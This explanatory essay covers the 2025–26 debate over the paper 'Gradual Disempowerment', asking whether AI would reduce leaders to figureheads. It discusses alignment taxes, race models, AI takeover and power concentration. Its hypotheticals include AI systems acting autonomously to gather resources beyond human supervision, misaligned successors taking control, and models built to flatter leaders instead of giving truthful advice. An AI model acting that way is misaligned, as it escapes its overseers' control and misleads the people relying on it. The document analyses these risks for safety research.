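# How Zvi Mowshowitz and Online Critics Received the Claim That AI Will Turn Human Leaders into Figureheads

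## The claim that leaders will keep their offices while AI makes the decisions

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, culture and states as AI replaces human work and decisions step by step, without a coordinated AI takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud introduced the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* at the end of January 2025. Earlier accounts of catastrophic risk from AI mostly described AI systems suddenly seizing control. The paper describes a slower route, in which no AI system has to rebel and each may do exactly what its operator asks.

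The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published an eleven-page version in July 2025 as a position paper, a format for arguments rather than experiments. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) moved their conclusion that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment into the title. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticizes the idea and closely examines the paper as one of two gradual scenarios.

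One consequence of the argument is that presidents, ministers and chief executives might keep their titles and go on signing documents while AI systems work out what the documents contain. A figurehead here is someone who keeps the title and formal powers of an office but no longer makes its decisions. The word does not appear in the paper, and what happens to officeholders is only one part of the argument. In the online debate of 2025, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the worry raised in the paper and several economists and AI safety researchers disputed it, but the debate was mostly about humanity's influence in general.

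### How institutions could stop serving people

The argument starts from why governments and markets serve ordinary people. One reason is explicit control, in which citizens vote and customers choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add implicit alignment, their idea that institutions serve people partly because they need human labour and thought to function. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs staff, so neither can stray very far from what those people will tolerate, even where nobody votes.

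Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led an alignment-testing team at Anthropic, gave a historical argument for this claim in 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), an interview Rob Wiblin recorded on 21 August 2025. He drew on the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account, in which Prussia began to educate its population in the 1700s because musket armies were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and those armies needed educated recruits. The elites disliked the change, but competition with other states forced it on them. Duvenaud infers that the same pressure could work in the opposite direction once machines do the fighting and the producing.

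One story about the origins of mass education is weak evidence for such a large prediction, and Duvenaud's own comparison of two oil states complicates that prediction. Saudi Arabia gets most of its wealth from oil, and its citizens have little room to act politically. Norway also grew rich on oil, but it had a strong democratic government that committed to sharing the proceeds. Existing institutions can evidently keep a state serving its citizens' interests when part of its income no longer depends on their work. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs its people for almost everything except the oil money.

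In this argument, AI replaces both human labour and human thinking. Once institutions no longer need people, implicit alignment disappears. Explicit control also weakens, because much of what backs it up depends on people's work. Duvenaud's example is the convoy of Canadian truckers who drove to their capital during the pandemic and stayed for weeks to protest against a vaccine rule. They had leverage because they had trucks, which they would not have in an automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to follow institutions' existing bad incentives more effectively. Clickbait is a mild example. Many viewers regret watching it and many producers would rather make something else, but the market rewards it, and would still do so if every producer had an obedient AI system.

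In the paper, competition explains why people who can see this coming would still allow it. When machines do a job faster and with fewer mistakes, a firm or government that keeps people involved is at a disadvantage. Duvenaud compares the human surgeon of the future to a child whom a parent brings to work and allows to operate. A hospital might like its human surgeons very much and still look reckless for using them. He thinks the same holds between countries, so states that let citizens take a meaningful part in government would fall behind those that don't. Much of the argument depends on this empirical claim about how strong future competition will be.

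The last step in the argument is that these losses reinforce one another. Economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a culture tells, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less money and less power to strike, which makes it harder for them to win laws protecting the jobs that remain. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could become effectively irreversible, which is why they call it an existential catastrophe. Duvenaud thinks the process will most likely be interrupted by something faster, such as a coup or an AI takeover, which the gradual disempowerment will have made easier. Kulveit and colleagues wrote the paper to show that people could lose control even without such an event.

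### Politicians as "passthroughs"

*Gradual Disempowerment*, in its discussion of the state, describes human politicians who "ostensibly make the decisions" while relying on AI to advise them, draft legislation and interpret the law. There are small precedents for all three. Schneier on Security's *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025) lists a Brazilian municipal legislator who in 2023 passed the first enacted law written by AI, and a US federal judge who in 2024 began using AI to interpret the plain meaning of words in US law. As for advice, Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026) describes how British officials used an in-house tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses into themes as evidence for an overhaul of the water sector. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240 by the government's figures,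 and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result.

No one became a figurehead in these cases. The British experts checked the AI's work, and ministers could still ignore the themes it found. But the cases show that AI was already being used for the tasks on which the prediction depends, when the systems were much weaker than the ones the paper describes.

Duvenaud was blunter in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he said he expects politicians to gradually let themselves be "puppeted", or to "become like passthroughs for things like ChatGPT". He does not think this is bad in the short run. Good politicians already rely on human advisers, and he thinks those who use AI for everyday business will be more effective and will seem to voters to represent them better. If he is right, voters would have little reason to resist the early stages.

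He also described a different way for leaders to lose control. Candidates will promise to protect jobs and keep humans in the loop, he predicts, but once in office they will find no workable way to slow automation. Voters will then elect someone who makes the promise more forcefully, with the same result. A politician in this position might write every speech and read every briefing herself, but she would have few options however good her judgment. The word "figurehead" covers both predicaments, but testing the first requires evidence about how leaders use AI, while the second depends on how much freedom competition leaves to governments.

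When Wiblin asked whether humans would eventually cede political control to AI completely, Duvenaud said yes, but added that this was not "the headline story". He used the word "figurehead" in the interview to describe kings who lost their power but kept the throne. His phrase "useless head of state" referred to humanity as a whole, the nominal owner of a machine economy that it no longer understands, so neither remark was a forecast about ministers.

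### Three questions about one budget

Arguments about figureheads often merge three questions: who makes the daily decisions, who can overrule them, and whose interests those decisions serve. To separate them, suppose a finance minister's staff use an AI system to prepare the national budget. The system reads every department's spending bids, forecasts revenue, settles trade-offs between hospitals and roads, and drafts the bill and the speech. The minister reads a ten-page summary over a weekend and signs the budget.

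The AI system made nearly all the daily decisions here. That alone proves little, because human officials used to do the same work and no finance minister ever composed a budget line by line. But such delegation can still shift power. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on Chinese administrative history to distinguish *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information on which a decision rests. After the An Lushan rebellion, the Tang emperors began to send urgent military orders through palace eunuchs because the regular bureaucracy was too slow. The eunuchs started as messengers, but in time they came to choose which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. They did not always need to falsify anything. The minister's ten-page summary puts the budget system in a similar position.

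*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority could outlast effective influence, but that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. The minister has the legal power to reject the budget, but to use it she has to notice that the draft cuts something she would have protected. She then needs a workable alternative, preferably from a source other than the system that wrote the draft, and enough time to put it through. Niu calls this difficulty a verification gap. When approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, approval becomes the sensible habit. Taken far enough, that habit becomes rubber-stamping, which means approving AI decisions without a real ability to judge or refuse them. Signing ten drafts unchanged would not show that the minister has reached that point, since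 she may have agreed with all of them.

Overruling also depends on somebody finding out that a decision went wrong. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after controlling for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that efficient institutions may absorb failures internally before they become a public issue. The figures are equally consistent with capable states having fewer failures, and Niu offers the comparison only as a plausibility check.

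Knowing who wrote the budget or who could have stopped it does not settle whose interests it serves, which is the question Duvenaud cares most about. He told Wiblin that whether humans or AI are in control at the top "doesn't really matter" compared with whether the state's incentives match those of its citizens. A machine government that still needed its people would frighten him less than a human dictator who did not need them. He even expects that in a good future people will have handed most decisions to AI, provided they would approve of the results if asked. By that standard, a minister who drafts every line of a budget herself to benefit a few friends may be worse than one who rubber-stamps an excellent budget. Proof that leaders can still say no to their AI systems would therefore count heavily against the figurehead prediction but much less against the paper as a whole.

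### Whose wishes the AI system follows

The critics' replies largely concern whom an AI system obeys. They use the term "principal" for the person or body whose wishes the system is designed to serve. For the budget system, this might be the minister, her ministry or the whole cabinet, and the three could want different budgets.

Single-single alignment means that one AI system reliably does what one person or organisation wants. The term comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), in which Andrew Critch and David Krueger (also a co-author of the 2025 paper) classified cases of delegation by the number of humans and AI systems involved. An institution could count as a "single" stakeholder if it was united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but they left open when a real institution meets that condition. A ministry at odds with its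 own minister probably does not. Critch and Krueger also doubted that the simple case would last. They expected that outsiders would want a share in the control of any powerful system and that its makers would have good commercial reasons to sell copies, which would soon lead to a world of many stakeholders and many systems.

The alignment tax is the extra cost or delay of using AI that stays under human control instead of AI that does not. If a budget system that explains its choices and waits for the minister's approval takes a month, and an unsupervised one takes a day, the tax is nearly a month. The larger the tax, the greater the competitive disadvantage for a government that accepts it.

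The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the strategy-stealing assumption in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Under this assumption, people with aligned AI can copy any strategy that works for a rival AI, and so keep roughly their share of influence. If people and their aligned AI start with nine tenths of the world's resources, they should end with about nine tenths.

Power concentration means that a few people hold most of the power, rather than no people holding it. Suppose the budget system obeys the finance minister perfectly, and she uses it to push parliament and her colleagues aside. The citizens have then lost their influence to the minister, who holds real power and so is the opposite of a figurehead.

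## Mowshowitz, Cowen and the dispute over competition

Zvi Mowshowitz gave the paper one of its warmest receptions. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay from early 2025, he wrote that he was in "violent super-agreement" with it, meaning that the paper understated its case and did not need all six of its core claims. He had tried to make a version of the argument himself, with little success. Most of the essay is about humanity in general. It comes closest to the figurehead claim where he predicts that every corporation and government will have to put AI in charge and remove its people from decisions, or lose to others that do.

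### Phase 1 and Phase 2

Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people must solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse of AI, or they lose. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, in which AI is better than humans at essentially everything, by a growing margin, and humans must somehow keep effective control of the future. They could instead accept the loss of control and try to arrange a good outcome, but he thinks this would be very hard, especially for a civilisation that loses control by accident. He expects gradual disempowerment by default in any world that gets through Phase 1.

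Phases 1 and 2 overlap, since the competition Mowshowitz fears in Phase 2 is already making Phase 1 harder. He expects the leading companies to give much of the alignment work to AI systems that are not yet reliably aligned, because a race leaves them no time for another approach.

Mowshowitz also thought "gradual" could mean a few years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had suggested that disempowerment might take five to ten years. Mowshowitz thought people could lose any plausible way to recover control sooner than that, and that this point of no return could come long before anyone dies.

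Mowshowitz added a seventh assumption to the paper's six claims, one he thought the paper had left unstated. The assumption is that owners will increasingly set AI systems to act autonomously because this is more efficient, and that owners who insist on directing their systems will lose to those who don't. He argues that someone who wants a certain result will give a superintelligent system that goal and let it gather resources freely. If she restrains her system, a rival with a different goal who doesn't restrain his will get his result instead. Mowshowitz thinks only active coordination could prevent this, and that such coordination would be very difficult. He expects the same competitive pressure to defeat rules that require human oversight.

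He then noted that the scenario does not require AI systems to be misaligned, to disobey or misunderstand their instructions, to revolt, or to collude against people. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, since better alignment does not answer it. But the argument then relies almost entirely on competition, so much depends on the seventh assumption.

Mowshowitz disagrees with *Gradual Disempowerment* about what gives ordinary people their leverage. The paper argues that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than by their citizens' labour, will have little incentive to keep those citizens represented. He doubts that this link is crucial and alludes to Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax, since those people could still vote. He thinks the paper's most important omission is people's ability to rebel physically. Many dictators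 have ruled without their subjects' consent, but they still had to keep them alive and able to work and fight, and had to fear a revolt if they went too far. He expects AI to remove these limits as well.

The remedies that would help depend on which side is right. If governments represent citizens mainly because they need their taxes, a government might preserve representation by changing how it raises money. If the threat of revolt matters more, settling who commands automated police and soldiers would be more important.

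### Cowen's case for lasting checks and balances

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, considered the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he began by asking when humans were ever in control, since nobody steers the world economy or decides where culture goes next. Cowen noted that the economist Robin Hanson had realised this some years earlier and still worried about it, because no reliable competitive process governs how cultures evolve. But if people have prospered for centuries without control, it is less obvious that lacking it in future would be a catastrophe.

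Cowen also expected ownership of AI to be widely spread. People were already cloning the Chinese company DeepSeek's models very cheaply, so he saw no reason the future should not be fairly decentralised, with many human owners keeping one another in check.

Cowen's most interesting argument is about a single person rather than humanity as a whole. One person has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, with or without AI. Yet societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals, because people collude too little to extract much from vulnerable individuals. Cowen applied the same reasoning to AI. Systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude much with each other, and rich people do not collude much either, especially across borders. He thought a serious attempt to model worldwide collusion among AI systems would count against the paper, and that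 "checks and balances forever" was much the more likely outcome.

Mowshowitz answered that the argument about the individual was irrelevant to the paper, since nobody was predicting that AI systems would collude. This dismissed the argument too quickly, because implicit alignment is meant to explain why institutions treat people tolerably well, and Cowen had offered a rival explanation. One worker's labour is dispensable, yet nobody robs him, which suggests that something other than his usefulness keeps him safe. A better reply would be that he lives under rules made for millions of people whose work institutions do need, so his safety is weak evidence of how people would be treated if institutions needed nobody's work.

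Mowshowitz's reply about control was stronger. He agreed that no single body had ever been in charge, but argued that human preferences, though unequally weighted, had still done most to shape events. Those in power needed people's cooperation, so people could change or replace a system that failed them badly enough. He added that if, as Cowen held, good outcomes came from incentives rather than from anyone's control, people should worry about a technology that changes the incentives.

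Mowshowitz was also right that the paper does not depend on collusion. He pointed out that the word never appears in it. In his view, it is people who would need to collude against AI to keep any influence in the long run, and he doubted that they could.

Both men therefore expect AI systems to compete. Cowen thinks this rivalry prevents anyone from becoming strong enough to exploit the rest, while Mowshowitz thinks it forces every competitor to drop whatever slows it down, including human supervision. Mowshowitz observed that checks and balances among humans do not keep monkeys alive. The comparison is fair only if humans are outside the system of rivals, as monkeys are outside human politics. If people own the competing AI systems, the balance is partly a balance among people, and Cowen's argument still holds.

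Mowshowitz denied that humans would own AI systems for long. He fears the decentralised future that Cowen described, in which everyone has an obedient superintelligence and corporations and governments have more powerful ones. He predicted that many people would choose to make their systems fully autonomous. He called the idea that humans will own and therefore control every AI system obviously false, but offered little support beyond a passing reference to the history of slavery.

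### Whether unsupervised AI still belongs to its owner

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also written about AI-enabled coups, identified a gap in this reasoning. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, he asked why competition would push AI systems towards owning capital themselves. A human owner could compete by letting her systems make as much money as possible without oversight, and she would still keep the proceeds.

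Suppose two investment funds each let an AI system trade without asking anyone, but shareholders own one fund and the AI owns the other. The shareholders' fund is no slower as long as they leave the system alone. Competition gives both funds a reason to remove supervision, but not a reason for the shareholders to give up their shares. The seventh assumption is about control, so Mowshowitz needs a further argument to show that people would also lose ownership.

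One possible argument for human disempowerment is that human owners spend some of their money. Paul Christiano considered this when he set out the strategy-stealing assumption. If unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to influencing the long-term future, while humans hold 99% and devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence over that future. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage for the AI, and it falls well short of disempowering humans completely.

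Davidson's point applies better to owners than to officeholders. If a chief executive lets AI run the company, the shareholders may stay just as rich while she becomes a figurehead. The finance minister in the earlier budget example does not own the budget, so once she stops supervising the AI system, she has only the influence that its instructions give her. Davidson would not necessarily object to this, since he expects humans to do almost none of the work or decision-making and thinks this would be good if AI served them well.

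Jan Kulveit replied that people might collect income in name only. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors collected customs from about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies collected and could use the money, but the present king has little say in either. The example shows that a title to income can outlast control of it. It is weaker evidence that competition among AI systems would take that control away, because the British crown lost its revenue to Parliament, a human rival that wanted it.

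Kulveit also argued that property rights last only while a state enforces them, so a world where people live on investments depends more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why this would be more true than it is today. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. That is a good reason to expect insecure property to do more damage in an automated economy, but not to expect property to become less secure.

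One of the paper's authors described how competition might lead people to give up ownership itself. Someone might accept a bargain that makes her rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI takes full control of her domain. Others would then feel pressure to make similar bargains, even if they cared about the distant future, because they would need power now to have any later. Davidson thought this assumed misaligned AI, since otherwise people could hand over control to a system that represented their interests. The author disagreed, and objected more fundamentally that the alignment tax might be so large that competition would stop people from using safe AI, even after researchers had worked out how to build it.

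### Krueger's two groups and Greenblatt's race

David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, debated this tax online with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Krueger thought it unrealistic to expect leaders to take AI advice and then decide for themselves. He argued that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, it would be suicidal for an organisation to spend hours or weeks on a real one. Greenblatt did not object to AI making the decisions. He cared about who ultimately gets to spend the profits, and argued more broadly that people's ordinary pursuit of power would keep some of them powerful.

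Krueger offered a simple model with two groups. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same thing, but only in ways that guarantee that its humans stay in charge. The more powerful group at the end of the week survives. Group A can use every strategy available to group B, plus those that B's condition rules out. Krueger predicted that group A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

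The rules of the model give A an advantage but don't determine how large it is. If B loses only an hour's work because of its condition, luck could easily matter more than A's advantage. Greenblatt also asked why only one group could survive, and whether B's relative power would keep falling or fall only once.

He proposed a race between two AI companies that start in roughly the same position, while governments do nothing. Company A wants power for the successors of its own AI systems. Company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B's lead is chosen at random, with equal probability across the range from −3 to +3 months, so that a trivial delay does not decide every race.

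If alignment is solved, keeping its humans in charge puts B at almost no disadvantage, and it wins almost half the time. Now suppose B must spend one month on safety work that has a 50% chance of success. To win, B needs the work to succeed and a lead of more than one month, which covers two of the six months in the range. Its chance of winning is therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

More generally, if the safety work takes *t* months, up to three, and succeeds with probability *p*, B wins with probability (3 − *t*)/6 × *p*. One month of work that was certain to succeed would reduce B's chance from 1/2 to 1/3, and the risk of failure reduces it further to 1/6. Competition directly causes only the first loss, although a company under less pressure could work longer and perhaps make success more likely.

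The result also depends on the three-month range. If neither company could ever lead by more than a month, one month of safety work would leave B with no chance. If leads ranged up to a year in either direction, the same month would reduce its chance only to 11/24, or about 46%, provided the work succeeded. Greenblatt's figures illustrate how a delay affects a race and are not a forecast.

Greenblatt thought the crux was that Krueger expected B to bear the alignment tax perpetually, while he himself expected B to bear it only once, to reach a certain point. A recurring delay matters far more than a single one. Suppose both companies double their resources every year. If B loses one month at the start, it stays one month behind and always has about 94% of A's resources. But if safety work delays every doubling by a month, B doubles every thirteen months while A doubles every twelve. B then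 has half of A's resources after 13 years and a sixteenth after 52, and the ratio keeps falling towards zero. In Greenblatt's race, three such delays would use up the largest lead that B could have.

Krueger expected AI owners to face the same gamble repeatedly. Even an AI system that tries to do what people want might offer to build a successor that has only a 90% chance of being aligned but will let its owners win if it is. He expected people to accept. After seven such gambles, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48% (0.9⁷). Owners who refused would have to pay for better assurance each time, which he expected to be extremely expensive.

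Davidson's notes give a reason to expect the tax to shrink instead. If early systems are aligned well enough to make progress on alignment, they could produce better aligned systems, which would make still more progress. Millions of such systems, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person, might work on the problem for years. Davidson allowed that the tax might not shrink, because alignment could become harder as AI grows more intelligent and its activities more complex.

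Neither Krueger nor Greenblatt had measured the tax or shown how long it would last. Mowshowitz's seventh assumption also depends on how long it lasts. If control slows down those who keep it in every round of competition, they will eventually lose almost everything. If it slows them mainly at the beginning, some will fall behind or lose the race, but others could keep a substantial share. Greenblatt doubted that even a lasting tax would produce what the paper describes, and thought it more plausible that AI systems' values would drift.

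### Mowshowitz's position in December 2026

Mowshowitz's view of the danger had changed little by the end of 2026. By then, people in the debate were using the word "handoverism" for planning to let AI systems take charge. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposed giving the future to AI but saw "very strong forces" pushing towards it. He complained that saying "handover is not the plan" is not a plan.

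Mowshowitz became more definite about the remedy between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 he considered refusing to build superintelligence the obvious suggestion, but it did not seem to be under consideration. As a fallback, he suggested asking an aligned superintelligence how to prevent gradual disempowerment. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he wrote that every alternative to a handover he knew of was either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI.

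Mowshowitz does not oppose all delegation. The news site Axios had reported that rival executives were criticising an idea said to be widespread at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent systems make some of their decisions. Mowshowitz called this framing uncharitable at best. He wrote that AI would of course make some decisions and was already doing so in his own coding sessions. He objects to losing control of the future, which a leader could avoid while delegating much daily work.

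In the same essay he praised a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to use AI monitoring to keep humans in control and aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz thought the proposal would still need a cap on the rate of AI progress, but Barak did not know a good way to set or enforce one. Such a cap would require competitors to slow down together, and Mowshowitz had already doubted in 2025 that they could.

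## The objection that AI loyal to its users would keep some people in power

Ryan Greenblatt, Tom Davidson and Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, each argued in 2025 that if single-single alignment turns out to take few resources, some people will stay in control because their AI systems will help them do so. This is the critics' main objection, and it does not require rivals to slow down together. The people in control might be very few, so these critics see the danger as power concentration rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

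The objection is that some people would keep power, even if particular officeholders lost it. A finance minister could become a figurehead because the AI system that drafts her budget obeys the president, or the company that built it. The critics would call that a concentration of power, since somebody still decides. They doubt that every minister, president and shareholder could become a figurehead at once.

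### Asking for advice before giving up control

Greenblatt's argument starts with the people who own capital or run states, each of whom has a loyal AI representative about as capable as anyone else's. Before giving up any important control, an owner or leader asks her representative what would follow. If it predicts that she would lose her power for good, she refuses or asks for a safer way to get the same benefit. Self-interest is enough reason for her to do this, so she needs no agreement with anyone else. The finance minister, for instance, could ask whether she would still be able to change the eleventh budget if she signed the first ten unread, and a loyal system would tell her.

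Greenblatt limited this claim to the case in which alignment adds no substantial burden. He worried that AI would let some people seize far more power than they have now, but thought this differed from the paper's scenario and needed different remedies.

David Duvenaud accepted much of this. In his replies on LessWrong, the forum that hosted most of the debate, he called it an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed, and agreed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be sufficient. He still doubted that a warning would always let people avoid the outcome. In a race to the bottom, everyone would prefer that all the competitors stop, but nobody can stop alone without falling behind. If agreements to stop are easy to reach, he wrote, people might be fine, and if they are hard to reach, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". People could then lose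 control even if the alignment tax were zero, because coordination would still be difficult.

Duvenaud sees the crux as whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and he said he was not certain of the answer. He imagined local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to commit to threats first, or the side with the weaker diplomat might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually lose out. The fear of losing out arises only if some governments have better AI than others, but the race to make threats could happen even among equals.

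In another of his examples, which bears more directly on officeholders, a government deploys a slightly superhuman AI system internally. Some officials want its instructions to favour world peace and others want them to favour domestic interests, so it receives a muddle of both. Factions then compete to edit the instructions, and the system ends up serving the growth of one power structure while everyone else permanently loses influence. Greenblatt's argument depends on a representative having one person to be loyal to, which this system never had. But if people still run the winning power structure, the result is the power concentration that Greenblatt predicted.

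### Roger's three conditions

Roger agreed that the paper's feedback loops would be hard to reverse once they started. He thought they probably would not start as long as AI systems did not lie egregiously or receive strong property rights, and there was no all-out war. He called it "only somewhat unlikely" that these conditions would fail. He preferred to work on them directly because he thought a failure would be catastrophic in many scenarios besides the paper's.

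Another participant gave about a 40% chance to something like gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration with the loss of democracy, and perhaps 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after precautions. The 40% figure does not contradict Roger, because it combines the two outcomes he was trying to separate.

Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that people could lose a great deal of power without any of the three conditions failing completely. He expected the condition on property rights to weaken first, since AI systems could hold power in practice without a legal right to it. He wrote that he had very little sense of what his own shares were doing, and that it seemed to him that many chief executives do not understand most of what happens in their companies.

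Roger answered that shareholders get paid anyway. He argued that people are happy to buy shares because what companies do is not massively different from what their shareholders want. He thought the owners of AI-run companies could probably fill the world with happy lizards if they wanted to. Douglas's examples suggest only that chief executives can lose control while owners stay rich, since he still seems to receive the income from his shares despite his ignorance of them.

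Roger also asked for one simple story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible. It had to end with AI systems colonising the stars in pursuit of values no human endorsed, while the remaining humans slowly starved. The story would need to explain how shareholders lost their purchasing power, and why no politician won an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods.

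He tried to supply a scenario himself, in which algorithms that maximise engagement mislead the public into supporting huge national AI projects that use up the shareholders' wealth and produce nothing except more AI. He found it much less likely that nobody would get rich along the way, whether shareholders, taxpayers or corrupt politicians.

Duvenaud came closest to answering this objection in another discussion. He described monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city, some of them with human representatives who argue sincerely for their interests. Other humans and organisations care only about their own growth. The representatives cannot always do business as well as these others, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies bid for the forest and the government taxes it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying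 rent.

In this story, the monkeys lose purchasing power because their cost of living rises faster than their income from investments. But monkeys who own a broad share of the city's businesses would also profit from the growth that raises their rent. They would fall behind only if the independent humans' wealth grew outside the companies the monkeys can invest in, or if loyal representatives were permanently worse at making money. The second possibility is a lasting alignment tax, which Greenblatt's argument excludes from the start. Duvenaud called the story the closest simple analogy he had found and invited people to say where it fails.

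### Whether a few leaders could coordinate

Davidson thought coordination would be fairly easy even if self-interest were not enough. He expected a few countries, mainly the United States and China, and a few AI companies to dominate, with dozens of people in charge. If alignment were solved, these people could have truthful superintelligent assistants that would warn them if they were about to lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he granted that there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment. He guessed that these were about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He made this estimate after a couple of days with the paper and did not base it on a model.

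He expected the leaders to face an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side gains by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Repetition gives each side a reason to keep the agreement, because the other can punish a breach later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each of two leaders and a year of mutual racing is worth 1. A leader who races while her rival holds back gets 5 that year, which is 2 more than mutual restraint would bring. Her rival then races every year, so she gets 2 less in each later year.

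If she values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) to her now. When *d* is at least one half, those losses equal or exceed her gain of 2, so even a fairly impatient leader would keep the agreement. The reasoning fails if a year's head start wins the race permanently, because the rival then cannot retaliate, or if the rival cannot tell that she is cheating.

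Davidson himself raised the problem of cheating when he tried to build the strongest case for the paper. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several competing geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. Hundreds of senior people, instead of dozens, would then have to agree. One country's AI system could not confirm that another's would keep a bargain without inspecting the other system's code and training data, and the second country would refuse for fear of leaking secrets. The leaders would also have little selfish reason to try very hard, since they would not die, and the universe would just go to uses that are worthless by human standards.

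In this version, AI systems do not seek power but are still somewhat misaligned. To compete, people have to deploy systems that give them a tiny amount of value and divert more than 99% to the systems' own goals. Ideologies that make this seem acceptable become widespread. Davidson found the scenario coherent but thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely. This was partly because culture often changes when an older generation dies, and he did not expect people to go on dying. One person replied that old people usually lose most of their influence well before death, as they leave work and fall out of touch, and that the same could happen to almost everyone.

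Davidson's second case, in which alignment is solved, challenges Greenblatt more directly. Companies know how to make truthful AI but do not sell it, because customers prefer flattery and honest answers make the company look bad. A company that will not admit this even internally may leave its own owners and staff without an honest adviser. Governments prefer systems that justify what they are already doing. A leader in this world asks for advice before giving up control, as Greenblatt expects, but she gets an answer designed to please her.

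A minority who wanted the truth could still make loyal successors and keep their share of the world's wealth. Davidson supposed this share might be less than 1%, and the minority might lose any vote on how to use the rest. He called the case "more convincing than I expected", but did not think it was a large threat. AI systems will have to be truthful wherever people can check their answers, and this honesty may carry over to other subjects. A company's employees would also have strong reasons to want honest models for their own use.

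### Advice that leaders do not want

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had mixed views on Greenblatt's argument. Optimistically, he agreed that people who hear that something bad is coming will ask what they can do about it, and that AI could suggest new ways to cooperate. More pessimistically, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI system that exists to satisfy their preferences will not create it from nothing. One of his examples was Hugo Chávez, who could have had excellent economic advice as president of Venezuela. An AI adviser would have changed his policies only if he had been willing to listen. Byrnes also cited COVID testing, where good advice was available but had not fixed the policy.

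Byrnes also questioned the inference that if someone ends up powerless or dead, her AI system cannot really have been aligned with her. This inference makes the critics' position look safer than it is. People's preferences conflict, especially those about the present and the future. A president may want to be in control in ten years, but also want to avoid quarrelling with her party this week and never want to question her religion. An AI system could faithfully follow her immediate wishes while she lost what she wanted in the long run.

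Developers could build AI that gives more weight to the wishes people would endorse on reflection. The wisdom would then come from the developers, and unwise customers might choose a different product. Byrnes's pessimistic side also noted that such a system would change its users' minds by design, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them in control.

The same tension affects a proposal from a commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, who wrote that gradual disempowerment is "exactly the sort of thing which corrigibility would solve". Corrigible AI usually means AI that accepts correction, but the commenter meant something stronger: a system that works as an extension of its user rather than as a separate agent. Using it would be like having prosthetic legs, whereas using an independent agent is like being carried in a sedan chair. The commenter admitted that this was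 still a concept, far from a technical plan.

Greenblatt agreed with the comment but noted that the paper did not. Duvenaud confirmed this, again citing collective action problems. Corrigible AI could be an improvement for the finance minister, since she would understand the budget herself instead of signing someone else's. It would do less to address Byrnes's worry, because an AI that acted as an extension of Chávez would presumably have helped him pursue the policies he already wanted.

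Another participant answered Byrnes with Paul Christiano's reasoning about one-time losses. People who ignore good advice will lose influence, but those who listen can keep theirs. If only 1% of people listened, humans might end up with a hundredth of the influence they could have had, and the loss would then stop. The 1% might also help the others listen. This is a reasonable argument against total disempowerment, but a hundredfold loss is enormous, and a president among the 99% would still lose influence.

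A commenter put Byrnes's examples to Davidson, who found it less plausible that AI advisers would fail to warn people enough about a future in which everyone dies than about one that is much worse than it could have been.

### Leaving the problem to later AI systems

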